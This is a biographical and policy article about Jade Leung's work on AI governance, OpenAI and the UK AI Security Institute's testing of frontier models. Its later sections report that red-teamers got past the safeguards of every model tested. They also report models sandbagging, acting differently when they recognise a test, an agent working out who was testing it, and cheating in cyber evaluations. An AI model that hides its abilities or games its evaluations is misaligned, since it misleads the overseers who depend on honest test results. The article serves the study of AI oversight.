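# Jade Leung: AI governance research, government testing of AI models and advice to the UK prime minister

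## From Oxford research to OpenAI and the UK government

Jade Leung is a New Zealand researcher and government adviser who works on AI governance, meaning the rules, institutions and habits that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. As of December 2026, she is Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the part of the UK government that tests advanced AI models, and Security Advisor to the AI Taskforce, a 2026 government body. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) also announced her part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She was AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser until the end of September 2026.

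Much of Leung's career concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whose abilities could pose serious risks to public safety. A model at the frontier one year may be unremarkable two years later. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. The AI Security Institute tests how far a model can assist with a cyber attack, and whether its safeguards would stop someone who wanted that help. In red-teaming, experts try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests a model before its developer releases it to the public. British testers have relied on voluntary access for this, meaning that companies agree to let them test models but have no legal duty to do so.

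### Auckland, Oxford and GovAI

Leung came to AI from engineering and environmental policy. According to Universities New Zealand's *Rhodes scholars are leaders for the world's future* (2015), she took a first-class degree in environmental engineering at the University of Auckland in three years. Some later biographies say civil engineering, but the announcement is the better source because it dates from the time of the degree. She then took a master's course in environmental policy at Cambridge. Her Rhodes scholarship, which pays for postgraduate study at Oxford, was meant to support a doctorate on how water, energy and food supplies depend on one another. The Rhodes Trust's *Jade Leung* describes a plan to study how governments assess critical infrastructure when sectors interact and the future is uncertain.

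Leung did not do that doctorate as planned. By 2017 Leung had joined a small group at Oxford working on the politics of AI, and the resulting thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), was in international relations. The group was part of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future. The group became the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, and Leung was its first Head of Research and Partnerships.

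Accounts of who founded GovAI differ a little, partly because the organisation began more than once. GovAI dates its founding to 2018 and names one founder, Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford. It also lists two predecessors, a Yale research group that began in 2016 and Oxford's Governance of AI Program, which began in 2017. GovAI's *Jade Leung* states that she "helped to co-found and lead" the centre, and describes no one else that way. The Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018) lists Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors of the Oxford programme. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, illustrates the 2017 launch with a group photograph of Leung, Dafoe, Bostrom, Ben Garfinkel (who now leads GovAI), Carrick Flynn, Baobao Zhang, Tanya Singh, Roxanne Heston and Laura Pomarius, but the photograph doesn't establish who the founders were. At most, the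 evidence supports the conclusion that Dafoe founded GovAI and that Leung was one of a handful of people who built it with him.

BusinessCloud puts Leung at GovAI from 2017 to 2020, although GovAI gives 2018 as its first year, because the Oxford programme started in 2017. The end date also looks right, since Clifford (2021) introduced her as a former holder of the post in *Jade Leung*, a podcast episode from January 2021.

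Leung described the centre's work on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* in 2019. She used "governance" to mean more or less everything outside technical AI safety, which is the study of how to build advanced systems safely and well. Besides government regulation, governance included company policies, reputation, public opinion and the movement of money and talent, because each can change what a developer does. GovAI sorted its research into three clusters. The first covered where the technology was heading and which inputs, such as computing power or skilled people, held it back. The second covered the politics among powerful actors, and Leung's own work on large firms and the US government fell mostly there. The third was about what good institutions would look like and what the governance of earlier technologies could teach.

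Leung thought a piece of research was worth doing if she could tell a story about whose decision it would influence, though she said much of the centre's work was still descriptive and did not inform any particular decision. The field was very small at the time. She told the interviewer that people in it were "consistently confused" and that it was at least a couple of years behind technical safety research in size and sophistication.

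In that interview, Leung worried that researchers in the field spent much of their effort on private AI laboratories. She thought they did so partly for good reasons, since the laboratories were building the technology, and partly because the people there were familiar and thought alike. She called this "putting all our eggs in a couple of very, very limited baskets". She was not sure what to do instead, and doubted that following every United Nations discussion would help. Within about two years she was working at one of those laboratories, and two years after that she was in government.

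GovAI left Oxford in 2021, after Leung had gone, and became an independent non-profit. According to Sandberg, it had grown into the largest team at the Future of Humanity Institute and left to escape restrictions from the Faculty of Philosophy's administration, including a freeze on hiring and fundraising that began in 2020. Sandberg worked at the institute for many years and warns that his history is not unbiased. The institute closed in April 2024.

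Leung also worked in investment. The speaker's biography for *Who do we want to control human-level AI?* (Leung 2019), a talk at Cambridge, lists her as founding chief operating officer of Soul Capital, a New Zealand impact investment fund, which seeks social benefit as well as a return. She may also have been a partner at Apollo Projects. Fundable's investor database describes it in the entry *Apollo Projects* as an early-stage fund managed by the Altman brothers, one of whom, Sam Altman, runs OpenAI. Neither GovAI's profile of Leung nor the government's notices of her appointments mention the fund, so the partnership is best treated as unconfirmed.

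### OpenAI, 2021 to 2023

Leung joined OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, in 2021 as a governance and policy adviser, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to the prime minister* (2025). BusinessCloud reports that she was promoted to governance lead in June 2022. She therefore ran the team for about sixteen months.

OpenAI's stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual work, for the benefit of humanity. *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), an October progress report from Leung's next employer, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, credits Leung with leading OpenAI's work on AGI governance and highlights three subjects. Frontier AI regulation concerns the duties that law should place on developers of the most capable models. International governance concerns how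 states might handle a technology that no single state controls. Safety protocols for coming generations of AI systems cover the precautions a developer takes as its models grow more capable. Leung also wrote two 2023 papers on similar subjects with many others, one on regulating frontier models and one on testing models for extreme risks.

Leung described the team's work more broadly and tentatively in *A chat with... Dr Jade Leung*, an interview with Monk that the New Zealand outlet Stuff published on 26 November 2022, four days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. She said the team's core task was to work out how to reach very powerful and general systems safely, if such systems turned out to be possible. She said it had to do this responsibly and democratically, and for the benefit of as many people as possible rather than a small minority. When asked who decides which human values an AI system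 should follow, she said that the question was incredibly difficult and that "we don't have answers".

She told Monk that she spent most of her time on the possibility that AI would stop being a purely economic technology and become able to compete with humans in intelligence. She saw no particular reason to think such systems impossible. She also had nearer concerns, including the risk of greater inequality, as progress in the preceding years suggested to her that AI would automate knowledge work before physical work. AI might also change what weapons states could design and how well they could plan a war. She called steering developers away from such systems a really big part of governance work.

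These accounts are good evidence of the governance team's purpose but much weaker evidence of what it achieved. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was introducing a new recruit, and Leung was an employee explaining her job to newspaper readers. Neither account includes an example of a decision OpenAI made differently because of the team.

### The Frontier AI Taskforce and AISI

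The government team that Leung joined was months old. Computer Weekly reported that ministers announced it in April 2023 as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million of funding. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June and found that the department responsible for AI had one frontier AI researcher among its roughly 1,500 civil servants. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused a doctorate to take the job.

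Hogarth (2023), in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, the team's first progress report, set out the case for having government evaluators at all. A model that approaches human ability at writing software could make cyber attacks easier, and one that gets better at modelling biology could do the same for biological weapons. Somebody has to measure how far a given model has come. If the developer does the measuring, Hogarth argued, AI companies end up "marking their own homework", so the job needs a neutral third party. The report appeared on 7 September 2023 and gave the team its new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce. (The AI Taskforce that Leung advises today is a different body.)

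A third party needs permission to test the models and people who understand them. The Taskforce got permission first, in June 2023, when several large AI companies promised it early and deeper access to their models. Recruiting researchers was harder. The government could not match the salaries that AI companies paid, and Hogarth said the hardest challenge the Taskforce had faced was persuading leading researchers to join. He tracked progress by adding up the years that his researchers had spent working on frontier AI, a total that rose from three in June to 50 in early September and 150 by the end of October. A few senior recruits can raise this total a lot, and it does not measure what the team could test, but it shows how little experience the government had started with.

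Leung and Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI, were the two recruits the Taskforce announced by name on 30 October 2023. Two days later the government opened the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the Taskforce was to demonstrate its early research on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. In TIME's *Jade Leung* (2024), Leung explained her move from OpenAI in terms of who should decide how AI is governed: "You really want a public interest body that is genuinely representing people".

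In a speech on 26 October, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced an AI Safety Institute (AISI) that would continue the Taskforce's work on a longer-term basis. AISI was set up in November, with Hogarth still as chair.

Leung entered government in October 2023 as a member of the Frontier AI Taskforce and became chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute (AISI) some time between February and May 2024. TIME combines the two steps, saying that Leung left OpenAI in October 2023 "to become chief technology officer" of AISI, and BusinessCloud gives the same month for the title. But AISI did not yet exist when Leung arrived, and the October announcement mentions no such post. The institute's *Fourth progress report*, published just before the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, lists the appointment among the things AISI had done since February and adds that Leung had joined "in October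 last year".

AISI had just over 30 technical researchers when Leung received the title. She and three research directors, Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal, led its research. TIME described her job as staffing the new organisation and designing and overseeing its evaluations.

On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the last change of name at the Munich Security Conference, from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. In a letter ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI also still studies whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, whether they could evade human control and how they influence people's opinions.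 It now has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

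## Who should decide how advanced AI is developed

Between 2018 and 2024, Leung's view of who should lead on AI moved from companies towards governments. Her Oxford thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, submitted in July 2019, is mostly about who will end up in control, whether or not they should. But much of what she later argued depends on its picture of how governments and companies behave.

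### The thesis

Leung argued that AI belongs to a small class of "strategic general purpose technologies", which have many uses, can create vast economic value and can substantially affect national security. She thought that states, firms and researchers struggle over such technologies in a fairly predictable way because so much is at stake, so we can learn something about AI from earlier cases.

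In Leung's model, each actor's goals stay the same, but their resources change. The state wants economic growth, military leadership and protection from risk, while firms want profit and researchers want to do research. At first, the government funds most of the research because nobody can tell whether it will lead to a product. Once the commercial value is clear, private investment comes in, the capacity to innovate shifts to firms and the technology spreads abroad. Later, a few firms dominate the market and the state begins to legislate in earnest, often after an accident or misuse has frightened the public. By then, the state has fallen behind technically, though it is still the only actor that can make law.

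Leung reasoned from this that two actors cooperate when their goals align and one has something the other lacks, and clash when their goals diverge and at least one can hinder the other. The words in brackets show what she expected to happen to each force as the technology matures.

| Relationship | Reason to cooperate | Reason to clash |
|---|---|---|
| State and firms | The state needs technology that firms are best at building (grows) | The state tries to stop firms spreading the technology abroad (grows); firms risk a public backlash if they sell to the military (grows) |
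| State and researchers | The state pays for early research (shrinks) | The state tries to limit the spread of knowledge and talent (grows) |
| Firms and researchers | Firms pay for research (grows) | Researchers object to what firms do with the technology (grows) |

She tested the model on three American cases: aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. In cryptography, the science of secret codes, the state came into conflict with researchers and firms.

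Until the 1970s the government had a near monopoly on cryptography in the United States. In 1976 two Stanford researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, invented public key cryptography, which lets people who have never been in contact exchange messages that an eavesdropper can't read. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a working version two years later. None of the five had ties to the government's classified research, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to regain control of the field. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the organisers of a conference that presenting papers on encryption could break federal law, but the conference went ahead. The next year the agency tried to classify two outside researchers' inventions and backed down both times after public protests.

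The NSA's relations with firms were more mixed. IBM supplied the algorithm that became the national encryption standard in 1977, but first cut the key's length by more than half because the NSA insisted. Many people suspected that the agency wanted a code it could break. But in the 1980s the NSA realised that private companies could meet some of its needs more cheaply, and it set up a programme to vet their products and help bring them to market.

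The fight over encryption came into the open in the 1990s. In 1993 the Clinton administration backed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls strongly but leave the keys where law enforcement could get them. Of 320 public comments on the plan, all but two were negative. The Justice Department agreed to buy 9,000 devices to start the market, but other customers bought fewer than 8,000. The government also used export controls, which let companies sell strong encryption at home but only much weaker versions abroad. Companies lost foreign sales, and many built a single weak product for both markets. The government relaxed the controls in 1998 and again in January 2000, which ended the dispute largely in the companies' favour.

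Based on this history and the other two cases, Leung predicted that laws, especially export controls, would increasingly constrain AI firms, and that the state would press them to serve national defence. She expected some firms to refuse on ethical grounds and others to sell to the military with little hesitation. She also expected researchers to lose influence, although employee protests at AI companies at the time seemed to suggest the opposite.

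Cryptography supports only part of this. The state tried to impose legal controls as the market grew, but by 2000 it had mostly failed. The case is good evidence that a government will try to control a strategic technology, but not that it will succeed. Encryption software is also easy to copy, so the outcome may have depended more on the technology than on its stage of development. AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to control. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which is consistent with Leung's prediction about export controls, although those rules mainly affect chipmakers.

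### From companies to a public body

While working on her thesis, Leung argued that companies should lead on AI governance. She made the case in a 2018 talk at Effective Altruism Global, a conference for people who try to work out how to do the most good, and the transcript appeared as *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (2019). She accepted the usual case for governments: they are the only legitimate political authorities, they alone can pass laws, and they have a mandate to provide public goods. But she thought them badly placed to lead while the rules for AI were still taking shape, because the problems crossed borders, the technology moved faster than legislation, and governments had too few experts to judge where it was heading. She thought they would tend to clamp down out of fear or do too little too late. The leading AI companies, she argued, had the experts and already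 operated across the world.

Leung assumed that companies cared about profit and argued that this could lead them to behave well. Bad regulation is expensive, so a firm has reason to adopt early the measures a government might otherwise impose. Customers and employees can also punish a firm, as Google, Amazon and Microsoft had recently found. Her best example came from biotechnology, where companies that make DNA to order began screening customers for malicious intent a couple of years before this became US policy.

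The thesis helps to explain the appeal of this view. If states and firms are heading for a fight like the one over encryption, a company that shows early how good rules could work might avoid it, and Leung listed that among the benefits. She also named IBM as a firm that had helped to bring strong encryption to market, which is an awkward example because IBM agreed to make changes to its algorithm for the NSA.

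Leung was clear that companies alone were not enough, because they cannot pass laws and somebody else has to check whether they keep their promises. She was also studying what governments could do. Slides from the Future of Life Institute (2019) list a joint project by Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, Leung, Cullen O'Keefe and Allan Dafoe on the US government's ways to influence AI companies.

An audience member pointed out that AI labs are not democratic and asked why their sense of right and wrong should match the public's. "I don't know, people," Leung replied. She suggested that one might trade some democracy for speed and better-designed rules, and that outsiders could lobby the founders of the few labs that mattered most. She could not say what the public could do if those labs went the wrong way. This is a serious gap, because public pressure only works when people can see a problem and penalize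 the labs for it. Leung conceded that pressure had not yet solved the problem of biased algorithms.

In the online discussion of the talk, one reader objected that Leung had made a straw man of regulation, since a modern regulator can set broad principles and let companies show how they meet them. Two or three years after the talk, a commenter at GovAI named Markus wrote that governments had become much more active, which counted against her first two claims. Markus also doubted that a company's incentives to behave well outweighed its other incentives, but did not think Leung had claimed they did.

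In her November 2022 interview with Monk, when she led governance work at OpenAI, Leung talked more about society than about companies. She said a good future would need caution in building and releasing AI, and close attention to how much control people give to which systems. Drawing on the philosopher Toby Ord, she said humanity is better at advancing technology than at gaining the wisdom to use it. She hoped people would become able to make decisions about AI "at societal scale", but she didn't say which institution would make them.

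In September 2024, Leung told TIME that decisions about how advanced AI is developed belonged with a public interest body and "by definition" outside the organisations developing it.

That appears to conflict with the 2018 talk, but changed circumstances explain some of the difference. In 2018 Leung was discussing only the early stages of AI governance, and one of her main complaints about governments was that they didn't understand the technology. AISI existed largely to fix that. Once a government can hire people who understand frontier AI, much of the reason for letting companies lead disappears. But this doesn't explain the phrase "by definition", which rules companies out even where they know more. In 2018 Leung had treated democratic legitimacy as one of several goods, and thought people might partly trade it away. She probably changed her mind about that.

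Most of this change came while she still worked at OpenAI, so the senior AISI post she held when she spoke to TIME does not explain most of it.

### The case for regulating frontier AI

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) argued that companies could not regulate themselves well enough and that governments would have to step in. Leung was one of the paper's 24 authors and one of its six lead authors, with Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek, Cullen O'Keefe and Jess Whittlestone. According to the authorship note, she contributed writing and research and helped set the paper's direction, but no author necessarily endorses every claim. The paper is therefore better evidence of the general approach she supported than of her view on any one point.

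The authors' argument starts from three problems, which they called unexpected capabilities, deployment safety and proliferation.

A developer may not know what its model can do. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, can appear quite suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Users also discover abilities after release. For example, asking a model to reason step by step turned out to make it much better at some problems.

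Even when the developer knows about a danger, it may be unable to prevent misuse. People keep finding prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and the same writing skill is useful for both company newsletters and propaganda.

Models can also spread beyond the companies that build them. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so more people could misuse such a model than could build it. When Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted copies on several websites within a week, against Meta's terms.

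These problems make one another worse. If a company releases a model without noticing that it has a dangerous ability, criminals and hostile governments may have copies before anyone finds out. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted rules that start to apply while a model is still in development. They thought rules for hospitals, power stations and other sensitive users of AI would be valuable but would miss some of the worst risks.

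They proposed three building blocks. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups would develop safety standards together. Regulators would use disclosure, audits and whistleblower protections to learn what developers were doing. Governments would make sure companies followed the standards, perhaps by giving an authority the power to fine companies that didn't.

Under the proposed standards, developers and outside experts would test a model for dangerous abilities and for how reliably it did what people intended. The results would determine how the company could release it. In the paper's examples from biology, a chatbot that could answer only school-level questions would need no special limits. An assistant that could help to create vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, would need strong safeguards such as identity checks on its users. If a model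 could design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic and order its manufacture, the company should not release it and should consider deleting it. Developers would keep monitoring a model after release and might repeat a lighter assessment every three months.

Licensing was the most contentious idea. It would let the government check a company's work beforehand, rather than only fine the company after it broke the rules. A licence to release a model would work somewhat like the approval of a new medicine. The authors also considered a licence to develop one, because thieves could steal a model before release and a company could use it internally without ever releasing it. They pointed out that experimental aircraft already need special certification in the United States, and that people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections. But they thought licensing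 was justified only for the riskiest work, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They wrote that it could be an excessive burden for the models of 2023.

### The case against licensing

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, feared that such rules would concentrate power. The authors thanked him for comments on their paper, and his essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), began as a red-team review of it. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never help someone do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer. In his view, the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the model itself from the public and offer a restricted service instead. But the people who hold the full model can do far more with it than the people who use the service. If AI becomes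 extremely powerful, that gap could make a few companies stronger than any state, and everyone else would have good reason to steal a copy.

Howard would rather regulate harmful uses, make organisations disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and let many people work on defences with open models, which anyone can download and modify. He argued that developing a model "cannot be a harmful activity", because a model does nothing until someone uses it.

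Anderljung and colleagues answer that last claim well. Developers often use models internally and test them on a small scale before release, so development and use overlap. Rules on use also do little to stop criminals and hostile states, who won't obey them. Howard's point about power is harder to answer. A licensing authority could supervise the companies with the strongest models, but it would not narrow the gap in power between those companies and everyone else.

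Howard's essay also argued that limits on training could not work, partly because people could pool the graphics chips in their gaming computers. If anyone can evade the limits, it is hard to see how they would give a few companies so much power. Perhaps, as he seems to have meant, they would stop law-abiding people but not thieves or governments. He thought there was time to wait and learn, and cited an estimate that transformative artificial general intelligence had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. Progress since then makes that estimate look far too low.

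A second worry was regulatory capture, where an industry comes to control the body that is supposed to regulate it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called on Congress to create an agency to license the most capable AI, as Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts. *Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, eight of whom listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research group. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had already argued against licensing in June 2023, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, subtitled "Non-proliferation only benefits incumbents". They also worried that if only a handful of companies could build the best models, many products would depend on the same few models and might share the same security flaws and make the same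 mistakes, and those companies would gain influence over what people can say and believe.

*Frontier AI Regulation* accepts that regulation can strengthen incumbents and says that governments should resist this. It suggests helping smaller developers with costs, involving a wide range of interest groups in rule-making, consulting independent experts, and imposing a waiting period before former regulators can work for companies they oversaw. These remedies are sensible but fairly ordinary, and they depend on a regulator with enough expertise to disagree with the industry. Britain's trouble recruiting AI researchers in 2023 suggests that such a regulator is hard to staff.

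The two sides disagreed less about open models than it seemed. Howard objected that no open model could meet the proposed safety guarantees, because anyone can retrain it for another purpose. Anderljung and colleagues agreed that open release could be an important public good, and wanted to hold back only potentially dangerous frontier models until developers could release them safely. They compared this to the way security researchers keep quiet about a software flaw until the company has fixed it. The comparison is too optimistic, because software companies can usually fix a flaw, while nobody knows whether an open model with dangerous abilities can be made safe.

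It is also hard to define what should be licensed. *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledged that its definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a regulator to use, and suggested starting with models trained on a very large amount of computing power, perhaps 10^26 operations. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that turning a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into a working rule involves value judgements and may sometimes be technically impossible. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) found similar problems with the comparison to medicines, because the product is hard to define and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) proposed regulating large developers as companies instead of particular models or uses. A footnote in *Frontier AI Regulation*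 had already noted that a government could license either the activity or the organisation.

By December 2026 several of the paper's milder proposals had become law. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, test their models and report serious incidents. The European Commission also gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers in August 2026, The Next Web reported that month. A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Neither the EU nor the United States required a licence to develop or release a frontier model. An American licensing law would probably be challenged in court, but according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) the constitutional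 right to free speech would not rule out such a law.

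## What government testing of AI models can and cannot show

Rules that require developers to test their models are only useful if the tests can find the dangers. Leung worked on that problem before she joined the government. In February 2023, while at OpenAI, she helped to organise a one-day workshop on testing models for dangerous capabilities, and that May she and 20 co-authors published *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper covers risks of harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Very few tests at the time looked for risks of that kind.

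"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes two kinds of test. A dangerous capability evaluation measures whether a model could cause extreme harm, for example by breaking into computer systems or helping someone build a weapon. An alignment evaluation measures whether the model tends to use its abilities harmfully, for example by resisting attempts to shut it down. As a rule of thumb, the paper treats a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming somebody misused it or it behaved badly. Before releasing such a model, the developer would need very strong controls on users and very strong evidence that the model behaves well.

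Capability is easier to test than good behaviour. Testers need to see a model do something only once to know that it can, but good behaviour has to hold in situations they never thought of. A model's statement that it doesn't mind being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* recommended using test results to guide decisions from the start of a model's development. Before a large training run, a developer would test smaller models for early warnings, and a worrying result could lead it to delay the run or train a weaker model instead. The paper also tied release to the results and called for testing to continue afterwards, as *Frontier AI Regulation* did two months later. It described a developer's own tests as irreplaceable, since its staff know the model best, but also called for independent auditors.

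### One risk, three kinds of test

AISI tested 16 models in its first year. In *Our First Year* (2024), Oliver Ilott, then AISI's director, and Leung described three methods. Automated question sets give a quick reading of a model's abilities from its answers to hundreds of questions. In red-teaming, experts on a particular threat work through scenarios with the model in depth. In a human uplift study, which resembles a clinical trial, researchers compare people who attempt a potentially harmful task with AI help to people who attempt it without.

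Ilott and Leung wrote that no single test was enough, and the AI Security Institute's work on biology illustrates this. Most of the published results come from the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

AISI began with more than 280 open-ended biology questions about topics such as experimental design and laboratory technique. People with relevant doctorates scored 38%. Models first beat them in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best did up to 60% better than the experts. A high exam mark doesn't mean a model can help in a laboratory, so AISI also had models write full protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and marked them out of ten. A mark below five meant something essential was missing. Models began to produce workable protocols in late 2024, and AISI checked some of them in a real laboratory.

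A model that can give dangerous information may still refuse to do so, so AISI's red team measures how much work it takes to get past the safeguards. An expert needed ten minutes and an already public method to get one leading model to answer dangerous biology questions, but it took more than seven hours and a new method with another model released six months later. Despite this progress, the team found a way through the safeguards of every system it tested, and was still doing so in May 2026. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, describes four AISI experts getting a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax after an algorithm had sent it thousands of prompts.

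A model's answer may still be wrong, or useless to a novice, so uplift studies measure how much AI helps people complete a task. In one, people without a scientific background tried to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable one as those who had only the internet. Odds are not the same as probabilities, so if one in five of the internet group had succeeded, for example, slightly more than half of the AI group would have. AISI also reports that novices with access to a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more did better. Effort may explain part of the difference between heavier and lighter users, since keen participants probably ask more questions.

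Together the three methods provide strong evidence that AI gives amateurs knowledge that used to take years of training. They can't show how likely an attack is, because that also depends on materials, equipment and whether anyone wants to carry one out.

### How quickly the figures date

By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 systems, and its results outside biology had risen just as steeply.

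| Share of tasks the best models completed | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% (late 2025) |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |

AISI estimated at that point that the length of cyber tasks a model could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. Within months it estimated a shorter doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. In mid-2026 its researchers found that this figure depended on how long they let the models work.

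Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and testers usually cap the number a model can use on each task. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports the effect of raising the cap on cyber tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. The length of task that the best models had an 80% chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled person would need, rose from about two hours to about 14. The trend for models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher cap. AISI also has a simulated network attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

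A cap on the tokens a model can use in a test cuts off the longest tasks first, and those matter most for safety. Newer models also gain more from a bigger budget than older ones do, so a fixed cap understates what models can do by more each year. Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, but on a set of health questions every model's score levelled off early. A law that set a danger threshold at, say, eight hours of expert hacking would have to specify a token budget too, or the same model could fall on either side of the threshold depending on the budget testers chose.

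The other 2026 result concerns open-weight models, the downloadable models Howard defended. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder reported AISI's warning that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. The short gap also limits what red-teaming can achieve. AISI can help a company strengthen the safeguards on its newest model, but about half a year later people can download a model with similar cyber skills and remove its safeguards.

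### What a clean result means

In September 2024 Leung told TIME that AISI was "the best single place" for a company to have its models tested across a range of frontier risks. Two months later she and Ilott wrote that AISI's tests were not "government safety certificates" and that AISI never endorsed a model's safety.

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, said in TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) that the science was not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks". More confidence would take far more resources, and he thought only the companies could run some of the necessary experiments, at least with the access AISI had then. Governments should therefore believe AISI when it finds a dangerous ability, but if it finds none, the model may still have one that more thorough testing would reveal.

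A model might also hide what it can do, which is called sandbagging. AISI has confirmed that models can do this when told to. Its researchers used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for models that planned to underperform without being told to, and found none. This is only partly reassuring, because the monitor looked for intentions that models had written down in their reasoning. In a few cases models recognised that they were being tested and acted differently. *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute's blog index, also summarises an April 2026 experiment in which an agent, a model that can take actions with software tools, worked out from inside an isolated test environment that AISI was running it. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Scores can therefore be too high because of cheating, as well as too low because of a small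 budget.

Outsiders can check only part of this work. Ilott and Leung said that AISI could not publish everything because results often contained sensitive material. AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had mainly shared its findings inside government and with AI companies before that report. The Trends Report doesn't name the models or companies behind its results, so readers can learn that some safeguards were broken in minutes but not which companies made them. There are obvious reasons to keep details of weapons tests secret, but it is harder to see why the public shouldn't know which companies had weak safeguards and whether they fixed them. AISI became more open about cyber tests in 2026, when it published assessments of named models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.

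### Access by agreement

AISI's reliance on the companies goes back to a negotiation in 2023, which TIME reconstructed. The companies had promised Britain "early or priority access" to their models, but nobody had settled what this meant. The government asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that its researchers could examine the models from the inside. The companies considered this out of the question, because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments might then demand them too. The government dropped the request when it became clear that a chat interface was enough for the tests it wanted to run, and officials privately conceded that asking had been a mistake.

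This left AISI testing models on the companies' computers, where company staff might watch. Some researchers feared that a company could use what it saw to make a model hide unsafe behaviour during tests. Shevlane and colleagues had raised a similar worry and compared it to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars passed emissions tests that they would have failed on the road. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of AISI's tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and AISI agreed not to type classified information into the models.

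AISI's testers therefore use substitutes. Irving said they could ask about a harmless virus, because a model that gives detailed advice on it could do the same for a dangerous one. This seems right for general laboratory skill, but such a test wouldn't reveal whether a model knew a particular secret.

The main criticism of this arrangement is that AISI cannot make a company do anything. TIME suggested that AISI could be seen as a taxpayer-funded helper to companies worth billions, which remain free to release dangerous models. AISI also needs the goodwill of the firms it examines, a relationship Irving said was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". In November 2024 Ilott and Leung welcomed a government plan to put AISI on a legal footing, calling it a critical step towards the "power and independence" it needed. Eighteen months later, The Star reported that AISI still had no regulatory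 power and that companies did not tell its researchers how they trained their top models. In October 2026, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

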